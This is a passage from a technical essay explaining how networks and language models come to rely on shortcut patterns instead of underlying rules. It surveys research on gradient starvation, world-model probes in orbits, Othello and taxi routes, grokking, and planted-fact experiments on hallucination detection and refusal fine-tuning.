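Both rates contain q, which starts at 1/2 and shrinks as the model improves, whichever feature causes the improvement. If both weights start at zero, w₁ stays three times as large as w₂. Feature 1's values are also three times as large, so it supplies nine-tenths of the score. When the model gives the right label a probability of 99%, yf is about 4.6, feature 2 contributes only 0.46 of that, and the gradient for w₂ is a fiftieth of its initial size. The probability of the right label falls to 61% if feature 1 is missing from a new case, and to about 2.5% if feature 1 points the wrong way, even though feature 2 is still just as reliable.

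This effect is called gradient starvation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) prove in *Gradient Starvation* that it can also change the result of training. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, making feature 1 stronger reduces the network's final response to feature 2. The proof assumes two classes, two features, and a network so wide that it behaves almost linearly. The same thing happens in the example above with a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). Training stops at w₂ = q/λ, and a stronger feature 1 makes q smaller.

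Pezeshki and colleagues also demonstrate the effect in an ordinary small network that separates two groups of points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the groups, and the network uses both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line can just separate them, and the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting made no difference. They note that starvation can also be useful, because ignoring the other features may prevent overfitting if the dominant one remains reliable in later use.

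The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which is about how often features occur. If every example contains feature 1 but only a tenth contain feature 2, the average gradient for feature 2 is ten times smaller from the start, even when the features are equally strong. Learning feature 1 then removes much of the loss before the network has learned much about feature 2.

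### The same tendencies in language models

Language has a few very common regularities and many rare ones, so one would expect frequency to affect which patterns a model learns. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that learning syntax hinders transformers from learning meaning. It assumes that the loss curves much more steeply along the parameter directions that serve syntax, and deduces that those directions dominate each training step. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the argument depends mainly on the supporting measurements. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that transformers learn interactions among few tokens before interactions among many. It also shows theoretically that one alternative to plain gradient descent has a weaker bias toward simple patterns, so the bias depends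 partly on the training method.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) analyzes a factual recall task in which a sequence contains a subject, such as France, and a relation, such as "capital", among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to give the answer. There are many more subjects than relations, so each relation occurs far more often than each subject. The paper proves that a simplified one-layer transformer goes through a stage in which it predicts from the relation alone. For the capital of France, it gives the capital of a random country. In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers to each relation, the loss stayed for a while at ln 8 (about 2.1), the loss from guessing evenly among eight answers, and then fell to zero.

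Nichani and colleagues call this a hallucination stage. It ends in their task because the model has enough capacity to store all the facts and is trained on each one repeatedly. They also prove that storing N arbitrary facts, each with M equally likely answers, takes at least N·log₂ M bits, so a model with less capacity will have to leave some facts out.

In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat pretraining as compression with a limit on model size. Under this limit, the best strategy is to learn syntax first and then facts in order of frequency. They trained models of several sizes on artificial biographies in which some people appeared much more often than others. Each model failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, and this threshold was lower for larger models. A model can therefore confabulate about a fact that appeared many times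 in its training data. This may explain the false titles for Kalai's dissertation. The singleton bound does not cover that case if the real title appears on several pages.

The theories so far explain why a model that lacks a particular fact falls back on a general pattern. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how little data can create such a pattern. The researchers fine-tuned five language models on statements about invented people. The training text gave everyone's city but only a fifth of the people's languages, and the models correctly inferred the rest. The researchers also replaced real links, such as Paris and French, with invented ones, such as a country and a programming language. The models often made the same kind of inference, and four examples of each pairing could be enough.

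They ranked the possible answers by the probability each model gave them, with the top answer at rank 0. For real links between city and language, the expected answer's average rank was between 0 and 0.13. Random guessing among the five answers of the right type would average 2, and 17 of the 20 results for invented links were better than that. The effect was common for invented links, but weaker than for real ones and sometimes absent. A link from country to programming language leads to false statements only because it doesn't hold in the world. Nothing in the fine-tuning text showed this, since the text contained no exceptions.

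Huang and colleagues trace the inference to inductive bias in a one-layer model. Part of the model can be written as either a product of two matrices or a single matrix. Both versions can represent the same functions and fit the training data perfectly. But in the two-matrix version, gradient descent favours a solution with a small nuclear norm, which tends to build the matrix from few independent patterns. People with the same city then share a pattern, and the inference extends to everyone in the group. If the training data includes the language of one person in a group but not those of the other three, the right answer for those three scores higher than every other answer by a margin of at least √(1/3), or about 0.58, where training requires a margin of 1. In the single-matrix version, the margin over other languages is zero.

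### Ten cities and a surname

Suppose, for example, that a corpus gives the birthplaces of many people born in ten cities, and each surname is associated with one city. With probability 0.9, a person's birthplace is the surname's city. Otherwise, it is picked uniformly at random from all ten. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of construction to plant associations in training data, and includes a theorem on kernel methods alongside the experiments.

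The random pick can also land on the surname's own city, so that city has a total probability of 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91. Each of the other nine has a probability of 0.01. If the surnames are spread evenly over the cities, a model that ignores them can do no better than give each city a probability of 0.1, which costs ln 10, or 2.30. A model that uses the surname has an average loss of

−0.91·ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01·ln 0.01 ≈ 0.09 + 0.41 = 0.50.

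The surname rule therefore removes nearly four-fifths of the loss. Because the exceptions are random, the model can remove the rest only by memorising each person. The rule also reduces the information needed to memorise each person from 3.32 bits to an average of 0.72.

Frequency favours the surname rule too. If 1,000 people share a surname, passages about all of them strengthen the same association, whereas only passages about a particular person help the model memorise that person's birthplace. Once the model has learned the rule, memorising the birthplaces of people who fit it reduces the loss only slightly. The gradient on the right city's score is proportional to one minus that city's probability, so it shrinks tenfold for these people as that difference falls from 0.9 to 0.09.

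For the exceptions it rises from 0.9 to 0.99. These people make up 9% of the total but account for 83% of the remaining loss. In this example, starvation therefore affects facts that agree with the rule, while the exceptions still produce a strong gradient. Whether the model memorises the exceptions depends on its capacity and on how often they appear.

For a person who is not in the corpus, the surname rule gives the best available prediction. Choosing the most likely city is wrong 9% of the time, compared with 90% for a blind guess. A chatbot that samples its answer from the probabilities is wrong about 17% of the time (1 − 0.91² − 9 × 0.01²). In both cases the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because the city rated at 91% is right for 91% of such people.

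### A sound bet stated as a fact

One could object that nothing is wrong with this pattern. The association is real, the model's probability is accurate, and no learner could do better for a stranger. The error would then be stating someone's birthplace without qualification when it is only 91% likely. This seems right for strangers from the same population as the corpus. The exceptions follow no pattern, so the remedy is to say "probably" or to abstain.

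The objection is weaker when the population changes. Suppose users ask mainly about the children of emigrants, whose surnames determine their birthplaces with a probability of only 0.3. The surname rule is now wrong 63% of the time, but the model still gives its answer a probability of 0.91. If the model stated that probability, the stated figure would be badly wrong as well.

It also fails when the model has enough information to do better. The question about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead already states both weights, so the association between lead and heaviness is irrelevant. A model that knows Jupiter's mass can calculate Io's orbital period correctly, which is better than adding "probably" to the figure from the planets' rule. Expressing uncertainty better would fix the errors about strangers' birthplaces, but the model needs a different rule to answer these two questions correctly.

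### When the underlying rule should win

Marty and colleagues propose a formula for when a learner should move from one rule to another. They model the learner as a compressor that picks the rule p with the lowest total cost,

L(p) + N·D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and N is the number of training examples. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule costs compared with the true probabilities. The first cost is fixed and the second grows with the data. A complex rule c therefore overtakes a simple rule s, which predicts less well, when

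N > (L(c) − L(s)) / (D(s) − D(c)).

The same trade-off applies to memorising. Sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 have 199 possible answers, so a table needs about 7.6 bits for each sum it stores. If a general procedure for addition takes 2,000 bits to describe (an illustrative figure), the table is shorter for up to about 260 different sums, and the procedure is shorter beyond that. Repeating the same 200 sums a million times would not make the procedure the shorter description, because repetition doesn't lengthen the table. Random birthdays follow no rule, so no procedure can replace a table of them.

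Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that the variety of training tasks had the expected effect on small transformers. In one experiment, each sequence lists balls drawn from one urn in a fixed set, where each urn has a different mixture of colours. When the set was small, the model behaved as if it had memorised the urns and was inferring which one the balls came from. When the set was large, the model estimated the mixture from the balls drawn so far, a method that also works for new urns. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a mathematical model of a different task. With 10 training tasks, the loss on test data rose during training, and with 100 it fell steadily.

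Longer training can undo this. For sets of intermediate size, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the model first used the general method and later went back to memorising. Their explanation is that memorising predicts the training sequences better but is more complex, and its advantage in loss counts for more as training continues. (Some small networks change in the opposite direction late in training, which researchers call grokking.)

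A model can also learn only some levels of a rule. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) analyses diffusion models, which are used mostly to generate images, trained on strings from an artificial grammar with nested levels. The number of examples needed to learn the rules up to level ℓ grows as v·m^(ℓ+1), where v is the number of symbols and m is the number of ways to expand each one. If m is 10, each further level takes ten times as much data. With too few examples, the model produces strings that are correct at the lower levels and wrong at the higher ones. False dissertation titles look similar, because their grammar is correct and their vocabulary suitable but their content is wrong. The comparison is limited, since the artificial grammar contains no facts.

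More varied data help against a shortcut only if they include cases where the shortcut and the underlying rule give different predictions. Only these cases contribute to the difference D(s) − D(c) in Marty and colleagues' formula. Suppose the underlying rule takes 2,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut and saves 5 bits on each such case. The underlying rule is then favored after 400 of these cases. If they make up 1% of the data, that takes 40,000 examples. If they make up one in 10,000, it takes 4 million. If there are none, the shortcut is always favored, as T² = a³ would be in a corpus that covered only planets.

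Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's colour was an unreliable shortcut. As predicted, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually, whereas the formula implies a sudden change. Applying the formula to a large language model would be much harder, because nobody has a list of the rules it might adopt or the values the formula would need for each.

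In a second version of the task, more data had the opposite effect. The images had small watermarks that predicted the label very well in training but were complicated to learn. With a moderate number of examples, the networks relied mainly on shape. With more examples, they switched to the watermarks, which would fail on images from a new source. Text also contains such cues. For example, the style of an astrology column helps predict which claims about the planets come next, so a model with enough data should learn to continue the column with astrology, however much astronomy it has also learned.

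## Experiments in artificial worlds with a known rule

In a simulated world, the experimenter writes the rule. A program uses it to generate sequences, such as planetary positions, games or routes through a city, and a network learns to predict the next item. The experimenter then tests whether the network has learned the rule or only some pattern that predicts the sequences well. The training data are all true and usually contain enough information to recover the rule, so these experiments largely exclude two of the four sources of error, false text and the lack of any pattern to learn.

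### Orbits without gravity

The main experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's law of gravitation. Keyon Vafa and three colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star of between 0.5 and 5 solar masses. They recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

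The network's predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network to output this force instead of the next position. They used orbits from our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The network predicted the force poorly at the other points. The researchers compared it with an "oracle", a simple method that was given the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and predicted the force from the two most similar labelled points. The oracle predicted the forces well from the same number of labels.

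The researchers then fine-tuned the network on thousands of solar systems. They looked for the law behind its predictions using symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples, which they call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
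| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples come from the same fine-tuned network, so it seems at least as likely that its predictions follow no compact law and that the program found whatever formula fit each sample. In either case, the network did not apply Newton's law. The same procedure recovered the true law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

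The comparison with the oracle is not entirely fair. The path of a light planet hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network couldn't work out the size of the force from the path alone, whereas the oracle had the masses. The researchers partly compensated by giving the network the true force at two points on each test orbit, so that it only had to account for the distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, so that both masses affected the motion. The formula for its predictions was m₁/e^r, which is also wrong.

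### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state of a solar system, so the researchers designed a more general test called the inductive bias probe. It measures whether a network relies on the true state when it learns any new task from a few examples.

The probe is easiest to follow in the lattice, the simplest of the artificial worlds. A walker starts at the first of five positions in a line and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences. They record which labels it gives to other sequences, and repeat the procedure with 100 different sets of labels. A network that extrapolates from the walker's position should give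 the two example sequences the same label in every repetition.

The probe has two measures. If m(x) is the label that the fine-tuned network gives to sequence x, they are

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same state),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to different states).

The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both are necessary, because a network that labelled every sequence 0 would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish one state from another. For orbits, the labels are numbers calculated from masses, positions and velocities, and the researchers compare the network's extrapolations with the oracle's. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

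They also applied the probe to Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses. The networks received 20 million games as lists of moves, without the board. Five kinds of network learned to choose a legal move more than 99% of the time in Othello and 100% on the lattice. The table compares three of them with networks of the same design that had no pretraining.

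| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

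LSTM and Mamba-2 networks carry a fixed-size summary from step to step, while a transformer can access the whole sequence so far. On the lattice, the pretrained transformer did worse than the other designs, and all the networks' scores fell as the number of positions rose from two to five. In Othello, pretraining left the transformer's score for respecting state almost unchanged and lowered its score for distinguishing state.

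The pretrained networks had still learned something useful about the board, even though they didn't consistently extrapolate from it. When the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained transformer to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained transformer. Pretraining also helped every other network on this task and on two similar ones.

### Different boards, same next moves

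The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping games by which moves are legal next, rather than by the exact board. They fine-tuned Mamba networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructed boards often had discs of the wrong colour, but they frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

The inductive bias probe gave further evidence. For pairs of different boards, the transformer's distinguishing score was 0.63 when the legal moves differed but only 0.46 when they were the same. All five kinds of network had a similar, statistically significant gap both in Othello and on the lattice, where positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves.

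Merging boards in this way need not increase the loss. Suppose that two boards allow the same four moves, and that the training games pick among legal moves at random. The best prediction for either board is a probability of 1/4 for each move, which gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, on this move whether or not the network tells the boards apart.

The difference between the boards may matter a few moves later. But by then a transformer can look back at the full list of moves and compute what it needs, so it doesn't have to keep an accurate board in the meantime. This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks that do carry a summary forward also merged boards.

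### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The work on orbits grew out of an earlier study of taxi routes, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper proves that a network has recovered the rules of its world if it accepts exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence. But a network can come very close to this standard without learning anything about the state of the world.

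In a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. Their compression score measures how often a network accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Their distinction scores measure whether it finds the continuations that are valid from one state but not another. They applied these scores to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

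One transformer learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections. Nearly all of its next turns were legal, and it found the shortest route between new pairs 97% of the time. However, its compression score was only 0.10. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced the share of valid journeys from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. These errors resemble confabulation because a direction to turn into a street that doesn't exist has the same form as a correct one.

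The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the journeys that a transformer generated. The result contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, they took correct journeys and added random errors at the transformer's error rate. The map drawn from those journeys was much closer to the real one, so the transformer's errors were not just random.

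Training on more varied routes helped a lot. A transformer trained on random walks through the city had a compression score of 0.50 and a near-perfect distinction score, and 74% of its journeys were valid even when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns. This result fits the earlier argument that data help against a shortcut only where the shortcut and the underlying rule give different answers. Random walks contain many odd turns, so they show how to continue after a wrong turn, which shortest routes never do. The random walks also supplied far more data, 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million, so variety may not account for all of the improvement.

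The contrast was even clearer in Othello. A network trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00, while one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 and played almost perfectly after any detour. The second network's success is compatible with the weak Othello results from the inductive bias probe, because the two tests used different networks and measure different things. The compression test checks which moves a network accepts, while the probe measures how it learns a new task from 100 examples. A network could follow the rules of Othello reliably and still not use the board as its basis for other tasks.

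### Boards inside the network

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether the Othello board could be read from a transformer's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. The researchers trained the transformer on lists of moves without giving it the rules or any description of the board. They then trained a small second network to read the contents of each square from the activations. This second network is also called a probe, but it works differently from the inductive bias probe. It recovered the board well, and the researchers could change which moves the transformer predicted by editing the activations to represent a different board.

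Later studies found that the representation is simpler than it first seemed. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of activations, can read the board if it classifies squares as "mine", "yours" or empty instead of black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that simple vector arithmetic on the activations steers the network's moves. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe works even on a one-layer transformer. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they all learn the board's layout.

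A successful probe shows that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. In the taxi study, a linear probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time, yet the transformer failed after a few detours. The Othello experiments are stronger evidence of use because editing the activations changed the network's moves, so it is hard to argue that networks trained on Othello have no model of the board at all.

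*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how a network can represent the board and still neglect parts of it. At any point in a game, some squares affect which moves are legal next and others don't. The paper measures how much each part of the training signal contributed to the network's representation of both kinds of square.

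The most direct part of the training signal, the loss on the next move, strengthened the representation of relevant squares but had an effect indistinguishable from zero on irrelevant ones. The network still learned about irrelevant squares in two indirect ways. Losses on later moves send a signal back through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. A transformer also uses the same parameters at every position, so what it learns about a square when that square is relevant carries over to when it isn't.

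As a result, linear probes read the irrelevant squares less accurately than the relevant ones, but still better than chance. The gap grew towards the later layers. Fine-tuning usually adds its new output to the last layer, which may be one reason the inductive bias probe finds weaker evidence of the board than probes of the middle layers do.

### Retraining with other encodings, contexts and objectives

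Some researchers have asked whether the failures come from details of the original experiments. *From Kepler to Newton* traces part of the orbit result to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The best linear map from its learned token representations back to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and under this map a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points. Without accurate distances, a network can hardly compute a force that depends on 1/r².

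In experiments with a simpler wave motion, finer bins needed more data. The formula fitted to those results implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With this approach, errors at first built up quickly when the network generated long orbits, but adding noise to the inputs during training largely fixed the problem.

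Even then, the network represented Newton's force precisely only when the researchers also shortened its context, the number of past positions it could use. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With a context of two positions, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity, which together with the force determines where it goes next, but too few to fit an ellipse directly.

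This result shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to compute a force, but selecting for accurate prediction alone may not favour a network that does. Networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who picked the network with the lowest error would have chosen one that used Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's force. The researchers also had to know something about the answer to choose a context of two.

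All the simulated orbits had the same central mass, so a network could represent the force well without learning how it depends on mass. Such a network might still fail on a moon like Io. A linear probe also doesn't show whether the network would use the force in a new task, which the inductive bias probe does test.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, changed the training objective instead. While the transformer learns to predict tokens, a small additional network learns to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. Both objectives shape the transformer. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues prove that if training meets both perfectly, each internal state must contain everything from the past that helps to predict the future. Giving the same internal state to two boards that differ only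 in their later consequences would then increase the training loss.

They tested this on the random taxi routes. A standard transformer, trained for six passes through the data instead of the original study's one, had a compression score of 0.65 and completed 85% of journeys when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns. Both figures were higher than in that study, so too little training may explain some of the earlier weakness. The new objective raised them to 0.71 and 95%. Training a transformer to predict several tokens ahead also gave 95% on detours but didn't improve compression. None of the networks recovered the map completely.

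### Where networks do find the rule

Small networks sometimes learn a fully general rule. The best-known example is modular addition, in which sums wrap around, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on about 30% of all sums modulo 113. It soon memorised these sums but failed on the rest. After much longer training, it became accurate on sums it had not been trained on. This delayed change is called grokking.

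Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network did this by examining its weights. It represents each number as a set of angles and combines them with trigonometric identities, so the wrap-around happens automatically. The network developed this method gradually while it still relied on memorised answers. A penalty on large weights then helped remove the memorised answers, which were no longer needed.

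Modular addition differs from orbits in a way that may explain why training found the general method. Knowing only one of the two numbers leaves all 113 answers equally likely, so half the problem is no help in predicting the answer. A table of memorised sums, the obvious alternative to the general method, fails on every new sum. For orbits, however, an ellipse gives nearly perfect predictions on new solar systems without any account of force. Grokking therefore shows that training can replace memorisation with a rule, but not that it will replace a pattern that already predicts well.

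*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* notes that Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbital data, with Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture. They used a graph neural network, which represents objects as points and their interactions as links. Because the laws of motion relate force to acceleration, the network had to learn only how the force depends on the bodies. This approach is promising for science, but it would be hard to use in a general chatbot because designers can't specify the laws behind every subject it will discuss.

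### From small networks to large ones

Large language models are trained with the same kind of loss as these small networks, which allows them to merge states in the same way. But a network trained on coordinates is never asked about force, whereas ordinary text contains Newton's law, explanations of it and worked problems. Training on text therefore puts much more pressure on a model to distinguish states than training on a list of positions does. The problem is probably worst for distinctions that seldom affect what people write next.

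A small test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* gives some direct evidence about large models. The researchers gave three 2025 models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, then asked for the force at the other times. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the Sun but referred to the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor.

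These models could certainly state Newton's law, so having a law in the training text does not guarantee that a model will apply it. But the result is weak evidence about how well large models understand gravity, because the test used only five solar systems, the models had to recognise an unlabelled quantity as well as calculate it, and newer models might do better.

Vafa and colleagues tested an earlier generation of large models on puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues completely determined the seating. The researchers then gave it pairs of different clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further statements could be true. GPT-4's compression score was 0.21, which means that in roughly four cases out of five it accepted at least one statement after one set of clues and rejected the same statement after the other.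 At least one of those two answers must have been wrong, although the clues were true and contained everything it needed.

It is also unclear whether remedies that work in small worlds will help large models. Teoh and colleagues used their new objective to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. It averaged 59.2% on standard multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token. They suggest that a bigger improvement may require larger models.

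## Experiments that plant facts and associations in training data

People mostly ask language models about particular people, places and works, rather than about systems that follow rules, such as orbits and board games. Researchers can study such knowledge by adding invented facts to the training text. If an invented person appears only in that text, the experimenters know everything the model could have learned about that person, including how often each fact appeared and in what words. They can leave a fact out, outnumber it with other facts or state it in only one form, and then see which false answers the model gives.

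Researchers have complete control over a model's training data only when they train it from scratch on text they wrote themselves. Many experiments instead fine-tune a finished model, which takes less compute, but the model keeps associations from its earlier training. Researchers try to limit this problem by inventing facts that the earlier text could not have contained, such as events with random dates in the future.

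### Surnames that usually give the answer

Wang and colleagues wrote profiles of 20,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. The pretraining text described each of the first 10,000 people in 50 differently worded passages. Fine-tuning added 30 questions and answers about each of the first 5,000. The researchers kept the last 10,000 people for testing.

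A surname determines an attribute in a fraction ρ of cases, and the attribute is random in the rest. In the earlier ten-city example, ρ was 0.9. At ρ = 0, the surname gives no information about the attribute.

The researchers first tested hallucination detectors, which try to identify false answers without access to the correct ones. They took 2,000 people from the pretraining text, created impostors by changing their middle names, and asked the model where each real person and impostor was born. Three detectors measured how improbable the model's tokens were or how spread out its token probabilities were. A fourth used attention patterns, and the fifth was a linear probe on the activations. The main score was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

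Some detectors did well at ρ = 0, but their scores fell sharply as ρ rose, and at ρ = 0.9 most had poor precision. The same happened when the researchers continued pretraining SmolLM2, an already trained 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of web text and the invented profiles.

Much of this follows from the probabilities. In the ten-city example, a stranger's most likely birthplace has a probability of 0.1 if surnames carry no information about birthplace and 0.91 if they do, while a well-memorised birthplace has a probability near 1 in both cases. The gap that a confidence-based detector relies on therefore shrinks from about 0.9 to about 0.09. If the model has memorised some birthplaces slightly less well, the probabilities for memorised and guessed birthplaces overlap.

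The impostors have no real birthplace, so the test counts every answer about them as false, even though guessing a birthplace from a surname would be reasonable for a real stranger. The test therefore shows that these detectors cannot distinguish a memorised fact from a good inference.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Wang and colleagues also tried refusal fine-tuning, which adds questions about unfamiliar people, answered with "I don't know", to the fine-tuning data. They then tested the model on 5,000 people from the pretraining text and 5,000 unknown people. Both groups' names came from the same distribution, so the model could not succeed by refusing whenever a name looked odd.

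As ρ rose, the model refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Models with between 100 million and 1 billion parameters all showed this decline, and the larger ones did no better. (These are small models by current standards, so the result says little about what happens at a hundred times the size.)

In a mid-sized model analysed in more detail, nearly all the lost accuracy came from refusals. The model almost never gave a false answer about a known person, even at ρ = 0.9. So the surname rule had made it harder for the model to distinguish the people it had memorised from those it had not, but had not overwritten the memorised facts.

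Learning to refuse questions about one attribute also had almost no effect on questions about the others, even at ρ = 0. A model that had learned to check whether it had any record of a person should have refused all six kinds of question. The trained model seems to have learned something narrower, tied to the kind of question.

The wording of a question can also act as a shortcut. In a variant of the experiment, questions about one attribute, such as profession, usually followed a fixed template. When template and attribute were unrelated, the detector based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the answer's tokens are, was almost perfect, with an AUROC of about 1.0. As the link grew stronger, the detector's AUROC fell sharply, and the model refused questions about unknown people less often.

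### A theorem about confident strangers

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for kernel regression, a method that predicts the label of a new point from the labels of training points, giving more weight to similar ones. Each input is a random point on a sphere, and each label is +1 or −1. In one region, which represents surnames linked to a particular answer, the label is +1 with probability 0.99, and in a second region it is −1 with probability 0.99. Together, the two regions cover about a fraction ρ of the sphere. Everywhere else, both labels are equally likely, so a learner can get the label right only by memorising it.

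The best prediction for a new point is the average label, which is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the first region, −0.98 in the second and 0 elsewhere. The detector uses the size of the prediction, |f(x)|, as its measure of confidence and flags any point where this is below a threshold τ. Ideally, it would pass the training points and flag new ones.

If the learner is penalised for complicated functions, its predictions approach the averages with enough data. It then predicts values near 0 for memorisable facts in the coin-toss region, so the detector flags them even though they were in the training data. In the other two regions it predicts values near ±0.98 for every new point, and the detector passes them all.

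At the other extreme, a kernel can be so narrow that each training point affects the output only at that point. The learner then reproduces what it has stored and gives 0 for anything new. This makes detection trivial, but the learner has acquired no associations, so it is useless for new cases.

The main theorem covers a learner between these extremes, one that fits every training label exactly and still predicts new points well. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. The learner gives new points values near 0 in the coin-toss region, and the detector works there. In the correlated regions, it still gives new points values close to ±0.98, so every fixed threshold below 0.98 fails there as the number of examples grows.

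The proof assumes that the kernel depends smoothly on the difference between two points and that the matrix of similarities between training points is invertible. It also assumes that the target function is smooth enough for the kernel to represent, which requires narrow transition zones between the regions. Finally, it assumes one of two conditions that produce benign overfitting. Either the number of examples grows as a suitable power of the number of dimensions, or the kernel has a very narrow spike added to it.

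Wang and colleagues extend the result to networks, including transformers, that are wide enough to behave like kernel methods. These networks differ considerably from a trained language model, whose internal features change during training. Under the theorem's definition, even a guess that is right 99% of the time is a hallucination. The theorem shows that a learner can be highly confident about a fact without having stored it.

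### A check on real models

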